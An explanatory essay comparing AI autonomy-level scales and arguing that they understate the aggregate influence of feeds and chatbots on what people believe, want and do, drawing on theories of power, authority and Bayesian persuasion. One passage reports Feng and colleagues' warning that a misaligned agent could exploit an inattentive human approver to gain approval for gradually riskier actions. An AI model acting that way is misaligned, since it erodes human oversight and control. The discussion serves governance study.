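# Why autonomy levels can understate an AI system's influence on people

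## What autonomy levels measure

Researchers, companies and governments use autonomy levels to rank AI systems by how much they do without a person's involvement. A typical scale runs from a tool that someone operates at every step to an agent that finishes a task alone. Organisations use the ranks to decide which systems need the closest supervision. However, a system that ranks low may still greatly change what people believe, want and do if enough people use it.

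On an ordinary evening, a person might open a social media app and scroll through posts that software has chosen and ranked for her. She asks a chatbot whether to repair or replace her ageing laptop, reads the answer and decides. Then she tells an AI shopping assistant to buy a laptop under a certain price. The assistant searches several shops, fills a basket and waits for her approval at the checkout.

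The feed runs on a recommender system, which is software that selects and orders the items a person sees, such as posts, videos or products. The chatbot is a chat adviser, a conversational AI system that answers and advises while the person decides and acts. The shopping assistant is an agent, an AI system that takes actions in an environment, such as running code or making purchases, to complete a task. The three differ in formal autonomy, which is how far designers have built a system to act without a person starting, approving or carrying out each step. The shopping agent has a good deal of it. The chat adviser has little, since it produces text when the person types and nothing else happens until the person acts on it. The feed is harder to place, because nobody approves the order of the posts, yet the software only shows them.

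### From undersea vehicles to AI

Engineers ranked machines this way long before chatbots existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how operators remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed a ten-level scale of automation. The scale runs from the person doing everything to the computer doing everything. The levels in between differ in who proposes an action, who approves it and whether the person is told about it.

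The best-known autonomy scale today is for cars. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car drives itself under all conditions). Regulators and manufacturers adopted the same vocabulary, and AI researchers wanted something similar. According to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the driving levels directly, with a scale that runs from AI systems that handle a single task under supervision to systems that handle every task unsupervised. Driving is one task, so it is usually clear how much of it the car is doing. The levels are harder to apply to AI in general, because someone first has to define the task, and that definition can change a system's rating by several levels.

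### Six levels for the AI's role

The most cited attempt at a general scale is a Google DeepMind paper, "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024). "Levels of AGI" set out to define progress towards artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Its capability scale compares a system's performance with that of skilled adults and notes how wide a range of tasks the system covers. The paper also has a six-level autonomy scale, which describes how a person and an AI system work together.

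| Autonomy level | Who does what | Examples | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil; typing in a text editor | Those that exist already |
| 1: AI as a tool | The person controls the task and automates routine parts of it | Search engines; grammar checkers; an app that translates a sign | Loss of skill through over-reliance; disruption of established industries |
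| 2: AI as a consultant | The AI does a substantial part, but only when a person calls on it | Summarising documents with a language model; generating code; getting most of one's entertainment through a sophisticated recommender system | Over-trust; radicalization; targeted manipulation |
| 3: AI as a collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Training at chess with a chess program; socialising with AI-generated characters | Treating the AI as a person, including one-sided attachments; rapid social change |
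| 4: AI as an expert | The AI leads, while the person guides it or does sub-tasks | Scientific discovery, such as work on protein folding | Society-wide ennui; mass loss of jobs; decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5: AI as an agent | The AI acts with full autonomy | Autonomous personal assistants, which the authors marked as not yet possible | Misalignment; concentration of power |

Morris and colleagues connect the two scales loosely. More capable models "unlock" higher autonomy levels, but designers and users still choose how to work with a model, and the highest level available may not be the right one. They give the example of a world full of self-driving cars, where learners, driving examiners and people who enjoy driving would still have reasons to use a car with no automation.

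The right-hand column lists heavy use of a recommender system, radicalization and targeted manipulation as risks at Level 2. Misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, appears only at Level 5, together with concentration of power. The best-known autonomy scale therefore covers the dangers of feeds, and Morris and colleagues do not rank them as smaller than the dangers at Level 5. The column gives examples of risks that each way of working introduces, without estimating how likely or serious they are. Morris and colleagues add that interface, task, scenario and user all have a large bearing on risk. They do not present the level number as a score for danger.

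The capability scale leaves out the number of users by design. One of the six principles behind it is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment", which means that a system earns a rank if it can perform the required tasks at the required standard, whether or not anyone has released it. Requiring deployment would bring in legal and social obstacles that have nothing to do with what the system can do. A model therefore holds the same capability rank with ten users as with a billion, which seems right for a measure of capability. The principle does not govern the autonomy scale, which is about use, but that scale also leaves out the number of users because it describes one person's dealings with an AI system. "Levels of AGI" does lean towards testing advanced systems for an ability to persuade or deceive, in an isolated environment, though such a test would again measure potential.

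### Five levels for the user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) narrow the subject to agents and describe the levels from the user's side. They define the user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI system. They treat autonomy as a design decision about how far an agent should run without its user. This distinguishes it from capability, since a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, and from what they call agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only call a calculator, but runs unsupervised in the background all day, has low agency and high autonomy.

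An example illustrates that autonomy levels are a matter of design. A user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, the tools and the request stay the same at every level, and only the user's role changes.

At Level 1 the user is an operator. She plans the research, opens the browser and picks the reports. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a page when she clicks a button and completes lines of code. It carries out a suggestion only after she accepts it.

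At Level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it. She might give the agent the reading and do the data analysis herself, and she can take over any of the agent's work at any time.

At Level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences, for instance to check that its references are reliable. The user can comment and request changes, but may be unable to edit the output or take control directly.

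At Level 4 the user is an approver. The agent needs the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. For example, it asks for a password, or confirms the format of a report before writing it. The user can also specify in advance which actions require approval.

At Level 5 the user is an observer. She receives the AI system's finished report and can read its activity logs, but her only control is an emergency off switch.

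Among products available in June 2025, Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot at Level 1, OpenAI's Operator at Level 2, Gemini Deep Research at Level 3 and the coding agent Devin at Level 4. Their Level 5 examples were research systems such as The AI Scientist.

The two scales use the words "consultant" and "agent" differently. At Level 2 of Morris and colleagues' scale, the AI is the consultant and a person calls on it, while at Level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the person is the consultant and the agent calls on them. Morris and colleagues reserve "agent" for full autonomy, a standard that most systems now sold as agents do not meet, as Lassiter and Bent point out. Feng and colleagues apply the word to every system on their scale.

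Feng and colleagues warn that an approver who has stopped paying attention may rubber-stamp whatever appears, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this to win approval for gradually riskier actions. Agents also have difficulty reliably identifying which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Adjacent levels can carry nearly identical risks. Feng and colleagues consider a Level 5 agent that can earn money on its own about as risky as a Level 4 agent that can do so after one click from its user. A person's formal right to approve an action is therefore weak evidence of real authority, meaning effective control over the decision.

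### Placing the feed, the chatbot and the shopping agent

The laptop purchase is the easiest case. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five user roles to 30 products. It put ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites from inside a chat window and needs user approval for sensitive operations such as checkout, at Levels 2 to 4. It put Perplexity's Comet browser at Levels 4 to 5, since Comet doesn't stop for approval once a user has given it a task. A shopping agent that needs its user only at the checkout is at Level 4 on this scale. It is also at about Level 4 for Morris and colleagues, because the AI leads and the person guides. Without the pause at the checkout, it begins to resemble the personal assistant of their Level 5. Morris and colleagues judged that such assistants were not yet possible, which is now out of date, at least for errands of this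 size.

Level 2 of Morris and colleagues' scale fits the chat adviser well enough, because the system does something substantial on request. If the user talks to it mainly for company, it would move to Level 3, which they illustrate with AI-generated characters. On the user-role scale, Staufer and colleagues put regular chat at Level 1 and "deep research" within the same products at Levels 3 to 5. They warn that users may not foresee when a request will set off real actions, since one chat window can cover nearly the whole scale.

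A chat adviser with no tools is barely on the agent scale. To enter the Index, a system needed at least Level 2 autonomy, write access to a computer and the ability to make three tool calls unaided. The criteria explicitly exclude systems that only converse. Staufer and colleagues also considered public interest, measured by search volume, and the developer's size and standing, but only for systems that passed every test of agency. A chatbot that only talks was therefore excluded, however popular it was.

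The feed fits these levels worst. Morris and colleagues place it at Level 2 if it supplies most of a person's entertainment. But Level 2 covers systems that act only when a person calls on them, and opening an app only loosely counts as calling on its ranking software. They place search engines, which also select and order items, at Level 1.

A feed probably has no place on Feng and colleagues' scale. They classify agents that receive a request and work on a task, and a person who opens a feed usually hasn't requested anything in particular. If a feed is placed on the scale anyway, it can land at opposite ends depending on which task is considered. If the task is deciding what to read, the person does it and the feed is a Level 1 system. If the task is ranking thousands of candidate posts, the software does all of it without her approval, and she is close to an observer at Level 5. Feng and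 colleagues do not make these placements themselves, and the placements are not a criticism of a scale made for something else. The two results do show that a feed has low autonomy only in the task of acting on what it shows.

The lowest level on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's autonomy scale, as Lassiter and Bent reproduce it, is "no-action autonomy". A system at this level may make recommendations, but only the human decides whether to act on them, so feeds and chat advisers both belong there by definition.

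### How levels guide safeguards

People build these scales to match supervision to the system. Feng and colleagues propose doing this with autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification and environment. The developer submits a working agent to an outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, along with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The outside body runs private tests and either issues the certificate or sends the case back. If the developer later adds a tool, such as one that can alter a database, the certificate needs renewal.

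An "assisted evaluation" would set an agent's autonomy level by the least help it needs to reach a chosen success threshold on a set of tasks. The agent first attempts the tasks alone, and if it reaches the threshold it counts as Level 5. If it falls short, a standby user helps, at first only by approving and rejecting actions, then by giving advice, and so on down the scale until the agent reaches the threshold. The procedure is laborious, since a Level 1 result can take five rounds, and it remains a proposal.

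Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) drew on Feng and colleagues' levels in its guidance for organisations that deploy agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework describes four degrees of human involvement. In the most restrictive, a person approves every action. In the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment. In the third, it needs approval only at failures or critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. In the fourth, it needs no approval, though its actions may be audited afterwards. The laptop buyer could fall under either of the middle two, depending on the price.

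IMDA treats autonomy as one of several risk factors. Greater autonomy makes an agent less predictable, so errors become more likely. The severity of an error depends on other factors, including the agent's access to sensitive data, the scope of its actions and whether anyone can reverse them. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, another framework from 2026, makes the same separation by treating reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it.

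In one of IMDA's case studies, the automation company Dayos applied this approach by scoring each type of internal IT request on the severity of a mistake, the ease of reversing it and the feasibility of human review. Its agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not work on the last 10 percent, which includes security changes.

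Other frameworks from 2026 also set stricter requirements for higher autonomy levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and attaches stricter controls to the higher ones. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines five "allowed" levels, from "hands on" to "mind off", and requires much stronger justification for the top two. This makes sense for a purchase or a database change, because a person can say no at a definite moment. Someone using a feed has no such moment. IMDA's list of risk factors, which it calls non-exhaustive, also does not include the number of people whose views a system might shift.

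### How experiments measure influence

An analyst can usually work out a system's autonomy level from its design, but not its influence, which is the difference the system makes to what people believe, want or do, compared with a stated alternative. The strongest evidence of influence comes from randomised experiments. Researchers assign people to groups by chance, for example by giving half of them a ranked feed and half a feed with the newest posts first. The groups should then be alike on average in age, politics and everything else. If their answers or behaviour later differ by more than chance would explain, the feed is the likely cause. This result applies only to that comparison, and comparing the ranked feed with no feed at all could give a different one.

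Researchers report such differences in two main units. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. If 40 percent of one group votes and 42 percent of the other, the difference is two percentage points, although the second figure is 5 percent larger than the first. For scores on a scale, such as warmth towards a political party, researchers often use the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. On such a curve, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to just above about 54 percent of it.

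## How a system that decides nothing can change decisions

Suppose the chat adviser tells the woman with the ageing laptop that a new battery would fix it, and she buys a battery. Whether the adviser influenced her depends on what she would have done otherwise. If she already had the battery in her basket, the advice changed nothing. If she was about to order a new laptop, it changed what she bought. And if she would otherwise have asked her brother, who repairs computers and would have given the same advice, the adviser made a difference compared with asking nobody, but not compared with asking him.

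Influence is always relative to what a person would have done without it. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, a book about how political scientists define and study power, starts from Robert Dahl's 1957 definition: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B "would not otherwise do". Any claim that someone exercised power therefore implies a second claim about what would have happened otherwise, and Lukes insists that this second claim needs its own evidence.

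The comparison can mislead if an outcome has several causes. Suppose a person sees both a feed and a television campaign, and either would be enough to convince her of something. Without the feed, she would still believe it, so the feed seems to have no influence. The same is true of the campaign. Lukes calls this an "operative" exercise of power, as opposed to an "effective" one that changes the result. To detect it, an analyst has to compare the actual world with one that has neither the feed nor the campaign.

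The opposite mistake is to credit a system with whatever its owner wanted and got. *Power and Luck* (2012) describes the political theorist Brian Barry's distinction between luck, the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness, the increase in that probability if you try. If 70 percent of a platform's users would have voted for the owner's favourite candidate anyway, and 72 percent do so after the owner promotes the candidate in the feed, the owner's influence is two percentage points and the rest is luck.

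### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and control

Influence in this sense can be good or bad, honest or dishonest. Several related terms imply more of a judgment and are hard to distinguish precisely from one another.

Rational persuasion means giving people reasons that they weigh and accept. Suppose a chat adviser correctly tells ten million owners of a certain laptop that it needs only a new battery, and they all buy one. Lukes is inclined to say both that this kind of persuasion is influence, because the persuader causes people to do what they would not otherwise have done, and that it is not, because people accept the reasons for themselves, so the reasons seem to be responsible. Lukes sees no way to resolve this. For the purpose of measurement, it has to count as influence, since ten million people acted differently. The advice was correct, but its influence matters because a mistake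 in the same answer might have moved the same ten million people.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion but disagree about what it is. Some say it bypasses or undermines reasoning, others call it a form of trickery, and others call it a form of pressure.

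Suppose a shopping site puts the laptops with the highest profit margins at the top of its results and a cheap repair kit on page nine. Every price and description is accurate. The shopper thinks normally about what she sees, so the ranking doesn't bypass her reasoning as people imagine subliminal advertising does, nor does it pressure her as nagging or emotional blackmail would. But Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whose account the encyclopedia discusses, define manipulation as hidden influence that the target is unaware of and could not easily become aware of, and putting the repair kit on page nine probably fits that definition. It may also fit Robert Noggle's version of the trickery account, in which a manipulator can mislead people in what they attend to as well as in what they believe, for example by drawing too much attention to something that matters little to their choice.

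Many of these definitions also require intent. If the software buried the kit only because few people had clicked on it, that would not count as manipulation under those definitions, even though the shopper might still buy the unnecessary laptop.

The site's operator might reply that something has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of "nudges", which are subtle changes to how choices are presented, with the example of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into people on a crowded subway train. He uses this as an opportunity to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Likewise, the need for some order doesn't excuse any particular order, though it doesn't follow that every deliberate ranking is manipulative. An experimenter could measure the influence of the repair kit's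 position by moving it to page one for half the shoppers, without having to decide whether the ranking is manipulative.

Coercion works through force or threats. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, so whether a proposal is a threat depends on the baseline used for comparison. Kiener's *Coercion* illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer if the baseline is what normally happens, but a threat if the baseline is what the slave is morally entitled to.

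Online marketplaces can produce a much milder version of the puzzle. Suppose a marketplace tells a seller that buying advertising will move her products from page nine to page one. This looks like an offer if they rank on page nine because few customers want them, but more like a threat if the marketplace pushed them down to sell her the advertising. Some philosophers would find coercion in the second case even if it is an offer. Kiener reports Zimmerman's argument that an offer can coerce when the person making it has actively kept the other from something better.

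For Lukes, influencing someone counts as control only when the change is what the person exercising power wanted. Next-word suggestions on phones are a borderline case. *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (Varshney, 2020) describes experiments in which these suggestions made people's writing shorter, more predictable and less colourful. The designers presumably wanted faster typing, not duller messages, so by Lukes's definition they influenced what people wrote without controlling it. Varshney uses "control" more broadly, arguing that recommender systems exert "controlling influences" and so deprive their users of liberty.

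A company can be responsible for effects it did not intend. Lukes argues that a drug company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over the public even if its scientists don't know about the danger, provided they could have found out. Cigarette companies, in his view, did not exercise this power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. A company that can run experiments on its own feed is usually like the drug company, because it could find out how the feed affects people.

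### Who really decides

The person using a chat adviser always makes the final decision, but may have little control over it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explain why, using a model of bosses and subordinates. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for instance, have limited control over their board, which the top executives may dominate, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

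In the model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects or do nothing. The projects look identical at first. Each person has a favourite, possibly the same one, but has to do research to find out which it is. The superior's research succeeds with probability *E*. If it succeeds, she learns what every project is worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. The subordinate's research succeeds with probability *e*.

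If the superior is informed, she picks the option she prefers, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends the option he prefers and she approves it. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the probability that the superior is informed and *e* is the probability that the subordinate is.

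Suppose that *E* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.9, and that 100 decisions come up. The superior is informed about 10 of them and makes those herself. The subordinate is informed about nine-tenths of the remaining 90, which is 81. Neither is informed about the last 9, and nothing happens in those cases. The subordinate effectively made 81 percent of the decisions, although the superior had the formal right to make all of them.

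She isn't being lazy or foolish. Let *B* be the value to her of her favourite project, and let α be the fraction of that value that she can expect from his favourite. Before the cost of her research, her expected payoff per decision is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

If α is 0.6, this comes to 0.1*B* + 0.486*B*, or 0.586*B*. If she rejected every proposal she had not been able to research, she would get only 0.1*B*. Choosing a project blindly would be worse still, because Aghion and Tirole assume that at least one project is bad enough to make a blind choice worse than doing nothing.

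The 81 percent depends on several other assumptions. Each person learns everything or nothing, and whether one succeeds does not affect the other's chances. Most importantly, α is above zero, so following an unchecked recommendation beats ignoring it. If the subordinate's favourite projects harmed the superior on average, she would stop approving them and the subordinate would lose his real authority. Aghion and Tirole also point out that an uninformed superior who knows one of the possible projects would lose her money can withhold approval until the subordinate gives her evidence she can verify that his proposal is not that project. Someone who asks a chatbot for sources and opens them is doing much the same.

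The superior also chooses how hard to research. Her benefit from raising *E* slightly is proportional to (1 − α*e*)*B*. With α at 0.6 and *e* at 0.9, that is 0.46*B*. If α rises to 0.9, because the subordinate's interests are closer to her own, it falls to 0.19*B*. The better informed and more trustworthy an adviser is, the less reason anyone has to check its advice, and the more real authority it gains. Overload has a similar effect, because a superior with too many decisions can't look into each one properly and ends up endorsing projects she would have turned down had she known more.

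Real authority still differs from influence. In a simple version of the model, only two projects are worth doing, and α is the probability that both people prefer the same one. If α is 0.6, an informed superior would have chosen the same project in about 49 of the subordinate's 81 decisions and a different one in about 32. The subordinate therefore changed about 32 decisions compared with an informed superior, but all 81 compared with having no subordinate, because the superior would then have done nothing.

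*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the theory to companies that use commercial AI systems to support decisions. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority even if managers still approve every decision. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate works harder when his superior interferes less, because he is then more likely to get the project he wants. This part of the model does not transfer to a chatbot, which has no obvious equivalent of the subordinate's private benefit.

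But the recommendations still reflect somebody's priorities. Park argues that many of those priorities are the vendor's, because the vendor trains the model towards chosen values, such as safety and honesty, before any customer uses it. Customers can change their prompts and procedures but not that training. Park tested versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after such training on 20 two-option management decisions. The trained version was much less able to reverse its recommendation when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. A manager who follows such a system gives some real authority to the vendor as well as to the software.

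*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) observes that machine outputs can also acquire authority through an organisation's rules, although the machine holds no position in it. If a company interviews only applicants whom its software scores above 70, the recruiters make every hiring decision but can choose only from those applicants. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) says that for human approval to be meaningful in research, the person must be able to inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for more checks, and have real power to override the recommendation. Otherwise, approval risks becoming "ceremonial". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these conditions raise *E* and let the person act on what they learn.

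### Influencing someone who knows what you are doing

The subordinate has real authority because the superior is ignorant. But Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that selecting a person's information can change her decisions even if she understands exactly how it was selected, she is perfectly rational, and nobody lies to her.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict the defendant, guilty or not. Both initially believe the probability of guilt is 0.3. The judge wants to reach the correct verdict and considers a wrongful conviction exactly as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor designs the investigation by deciding which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full result.

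If 30 of 100 such defendants are guilty and the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge still thinks each one is guilty with probability 0.3 and acquits them all. If he runs a perfect test, she convicts the 30 guilty ones. His best option is a less accurate test that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones.

| | Result "guilty" | Result "innocent" | Total |
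|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge knows how the test works. When the result is "innocent", she is certain that the defendant is innocent and acquits. When it is "guilty", she knows that 30 of the 60 people with this result are guilty, so the probability of guilt is exactly 0.5, and she convicts. (At 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. He could avoid the tie by making the test slightly more accurate.) She convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent.

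The prosecutor cannot get 61 convictions. If the test also caught a thirty-first innocent person, a "guilty" result would mean a 30/61 probability of guilt, just under 0.5, and the judge would acquit everyone. More generally, a rational person's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average to what she believed before. Here, the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0 in 40 percent of cases and at 0.5 in the other 60 percent, which averages 0.3. The prosecutor can't change that average, but he can choose how to spread her beliefs around it. He gains nothing from leaving her slightly suspicious of someone she will acquit, or more than barely convinced about someone she will convict.

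The test doesn't help the judge. She is right in 70 cases out of 100: the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits. She would have been right just as often if she had ignored the test and acquitted everyone. With the perfect test, she would have been right every time.

This works because the judge has to choose between two actions. When her belief that a defendant is guilty is around 0.3, a small change in it doesn't affect her verdict, so the prosecutor loses nothing by making her less suspicious of some defendants in order to make her suspicious enough of others to convict them. Many ordinary decisions are also choices between two actions, including whether to buy something, click on it or vote.

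The courtroom example also works with an online shop that shows one laptop to each of 100 customers. Thirty of the laptops suit the customers who see them, and customers buy if a laptop has at least a 50% chance of suiting them. If the shop puts a "recommended" badge on all 30 suitable laptops and on 30 of the others, it sells 60, twice as many as if it badged only the suitable ones. It still sells 60 if it publishes the rule for awarding badges.

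Like the prosecutor's test, a fixed ranking rule is chosen before the operator knows the result for any item, and software then applies it automatically. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention similar cases, such as a school that adopts a coarse grading policy or an agency that chooses how to score hospitals.

The comparison is imperfect because the law holds the prosecutor to his test, while the operator of a feed can often rewrite the ranking rule overnight or promote an item by hand. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a related situation, in which a central bank's report sometimes follows an announced procedure and sometimes contains whatever a political leader wants, and the firm reading it can't tell which. This situation reduces to Kamenica and Gentzkow's only if the bank always follows the procedure.

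Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor would do no better in any other game of communication with the judge, including one with a weaker commitment, so 60 percent is an upper limit. But the limit holds only if the person being persuaded reasons correctly about where her information comes from, and most people don't know how a feed ranks posts. If the shop's customers believed that every badge was accurate, the shop could put one on all 100 laptops and sell them all.

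The prosecutor also knows exactly what the judge believes beforehand. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) instead considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40 percent of defendants. This is closer to a platform that can see what people clicked on but not what they were thinking. A real platform also faces millions of people with different beliefs, many of whom can get information elsewhere, so the 60 percent is not an estimate of what any feed can achieve. The example proves that influence can be large even when the reporting is accurate, the method is known and the audience is rational.

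### Winning, setting the agenda and shaping wants

Political scientists had a similar argument about city government in the 1950s and 1960s, which shows what a scale based on who decides will miss. Dahl studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision, he recorded whose proposals were adopted, whose failed, and who vetoed other people's proposals. He counted the people with the largest share of successes as the most influential. Lukes calls this the one-dimensional view of power.

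Autonomy scales detect a shopping agent that buys a laptop without asking, but they can miss the influence of a feed or a chat adviser because neither makes decisions of this kind.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that Dahl had counted only the issues that reached a decision. Powerful people can also keep an issue from coming up for a decision at all, which Lukes calls the second dimension of power. The shopping site has something like this power when it puts the repair kit on page nine, and so does the prosecutor, who decides what evidence will exist. Autonomy scales capture a little of this. Sheridan and Verplank's levels, for example, depend partly on whether the person or the computer proposes an action. But a system's level is the same whether it proposes the five best options or the five most profitable ones.

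Lukes added a third dimension, the shaping of wants, which he calls "the supreme exercise of power". If A can get B to want what suits A, there will be no disagreement to observe. Suppose that after a year of watching videos about new gadgets, the woman with the ageing laptop wants a new one every spring. She searches for it, compares prices and pays without help from an AI system. Her purchase would not raise the feed's autonomy level. Whether feeds change people's wants, and whether their operators have an incentive to make them do so, are empirical questions that an autonomy scale cannot answer.

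Lukes's main example is Matthew Crenson's study of Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, and Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributed the difference to US Steel, which had built Gary and dominated it, while East Chicago had several steel companies. US Steel hardly had to do anything, because its reputation for power was enough to keep the subject off the agenda for years. Its executives would agree that air pollution was terrible and then take no position. Lukes places the study on the border between agenda-setting and shaping what people want, because Crenson also argued that local institutions affected what people chose to care about.

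Critics of this approach raised a serious objection, asking on what grounds a researcher can claim that people who say they are content would have wanted something else. Nelson Polsby argued that for each thing that happens in a city, infinitely many others do not, and that outsiders have no business choosing which of these the residents should have cared about. A researcher who can dismiss people's stated views as "false consciousness" can never be proved wrong. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people fail to act as a theory of their interests predicts, either someone is exercising power over them or the theory is mistaken, and their behaviour does not show which.

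Lukes replied that power can exist even where it is hard to demonstrate, and that indirect evidence is often available. Gary could be compared with East Chicago, and few would dispute that people prefer not to be poisoned. Lukes argued that low-caste Indians had not simply accepted the caste system, because large numbers of Untouchables converted to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which offered them a way out. He conceded that such evidence is never conclusive. Where there is no comparable case and people have no way out, the critics are right that the claim rests on the researcher's own opinion of what people would otherwise have wanted.

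For a feed, a randomised experiment can replace some of that opinion with evidence, without anyone having to decide what is good for the participants, because each group shows what the other would have wanted if given its feed. But the experiment can miss long-term influence, because people in both groups may already have used a feed for ten years, and a few weeks on a different one may not undo the effects.

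An experiment also can't show whether the new wants are against a person's interests. In 1974, Lukes defined A's power over B as affecting B in a way contrary to B's interests. In the 2005 edition of his book, he called this a mistake, because people can also be powerful by advancing the interests of others. A feed that made a million people want to exercise more would have as much influence as one that made a million people want new laptops.

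## The argument that autonomy levels miss aggregate influence

The case against ranking AI systems by autonomy level alone has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Organisations use autonomy levels to decide which AI systems need the most scrutiny.
2. A level describes who starts, approves and carries out the steps within one use of a system.
3. Aggregate influence, which is a system's influence added up over everyone it affects, also depends on how many people the system reaches, how often it reaches them, how much each exposure changes, how long the changes last and whether they point the same way across users.
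4. Some systems with low autonomy levels score high on these.
5. Therefore, ranking systems by level alone can put scrutiny in the wrong place.

The argument requires only that some systems with low autonomy influence people more than some with high autonomy, and that influence is a reason for scrutiny. Autonomy levels may still be useful, and the most autonomous systems may usually be the ones that most need watching.

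### How much organisations rely on autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose that the strength of oversight should "directly correspond to the agent's level of independence". Periodic review may be enough for an agent with restricted autonomy, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it.

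However, the first premise is fully true of only some organisations, because few frameworks look at autonomy alone. IMDA also considers what an agent can do and whether anyone can undo its actions. The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that whether a system is high-risk depends partly on its intended use. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose AI system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and rules out high-risk uses in all the relevant documents. A chatbot that only talks could therefore be high-risk.

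Adding other factors to an autonomy rating doesn't solve the problem if those factors also describe one use at a time. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a risk score for AI agents in financial firms. It combines an autonomy rating from 1 to 5 with a rating for the agent's tools and an impact rating from 1 to 10, which reflects the worst harm an incorrect output could do. Looking up information scores 1 for impact, giving recommendations to a person with the authority to make important decisions scores 5, and direct access to a trading or credit system with no human confirmation scores 10. These benchmarks don't mention how many people receive the recommendations. That hardly matters inside a bank, where only a few employees will read any one of them, but it would make the benchmarks a poor fit for a public chatbot.

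Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come closer to measuring influence, because they also rate an agent's efficacy, meaning its power to affect its environment, from 0 to 5. An agent that acts directly on the physical world scores one point higher than one with the same degree of impact through people, who must interpret its output and act on it. They give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 and a Waymo self-driving car a 4, although a chatbot can answer millions of people in a day, while one car affects its passengers and the traffic around it. In a footnote, they accept that adding dimensions such as scale and reversibility could improve the rating. The rating can already reflect some mass influence, since a system with "comprehensive" impact through people would score 4, the same as the car. An assessor might give a feed that score if they took its environment to be a whole country's opinions, but not if they took it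 to be a single user's evening.

### What aggregate influence depends on

Suppose a feed shows videos about new laptops to 10 million people, five times each in a month. Each showing makes one viewer in 1,000 decide to replace a laptop they would otherwise have kept. Multiplying the reach (10 million), the frequency (five) and the effect per exposure (0.1 percentage points) gives 50,000 changed decisions a month.

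The number of people under the videos' influence at any one time depends on how long the influence lasts. If the wish for a new laptop fades after a week, about 12,000 people have it on an average day. If it lasts six months, the number builds up to 300,000. Anyone who buys a laptop before the wish fades has still spent the money.

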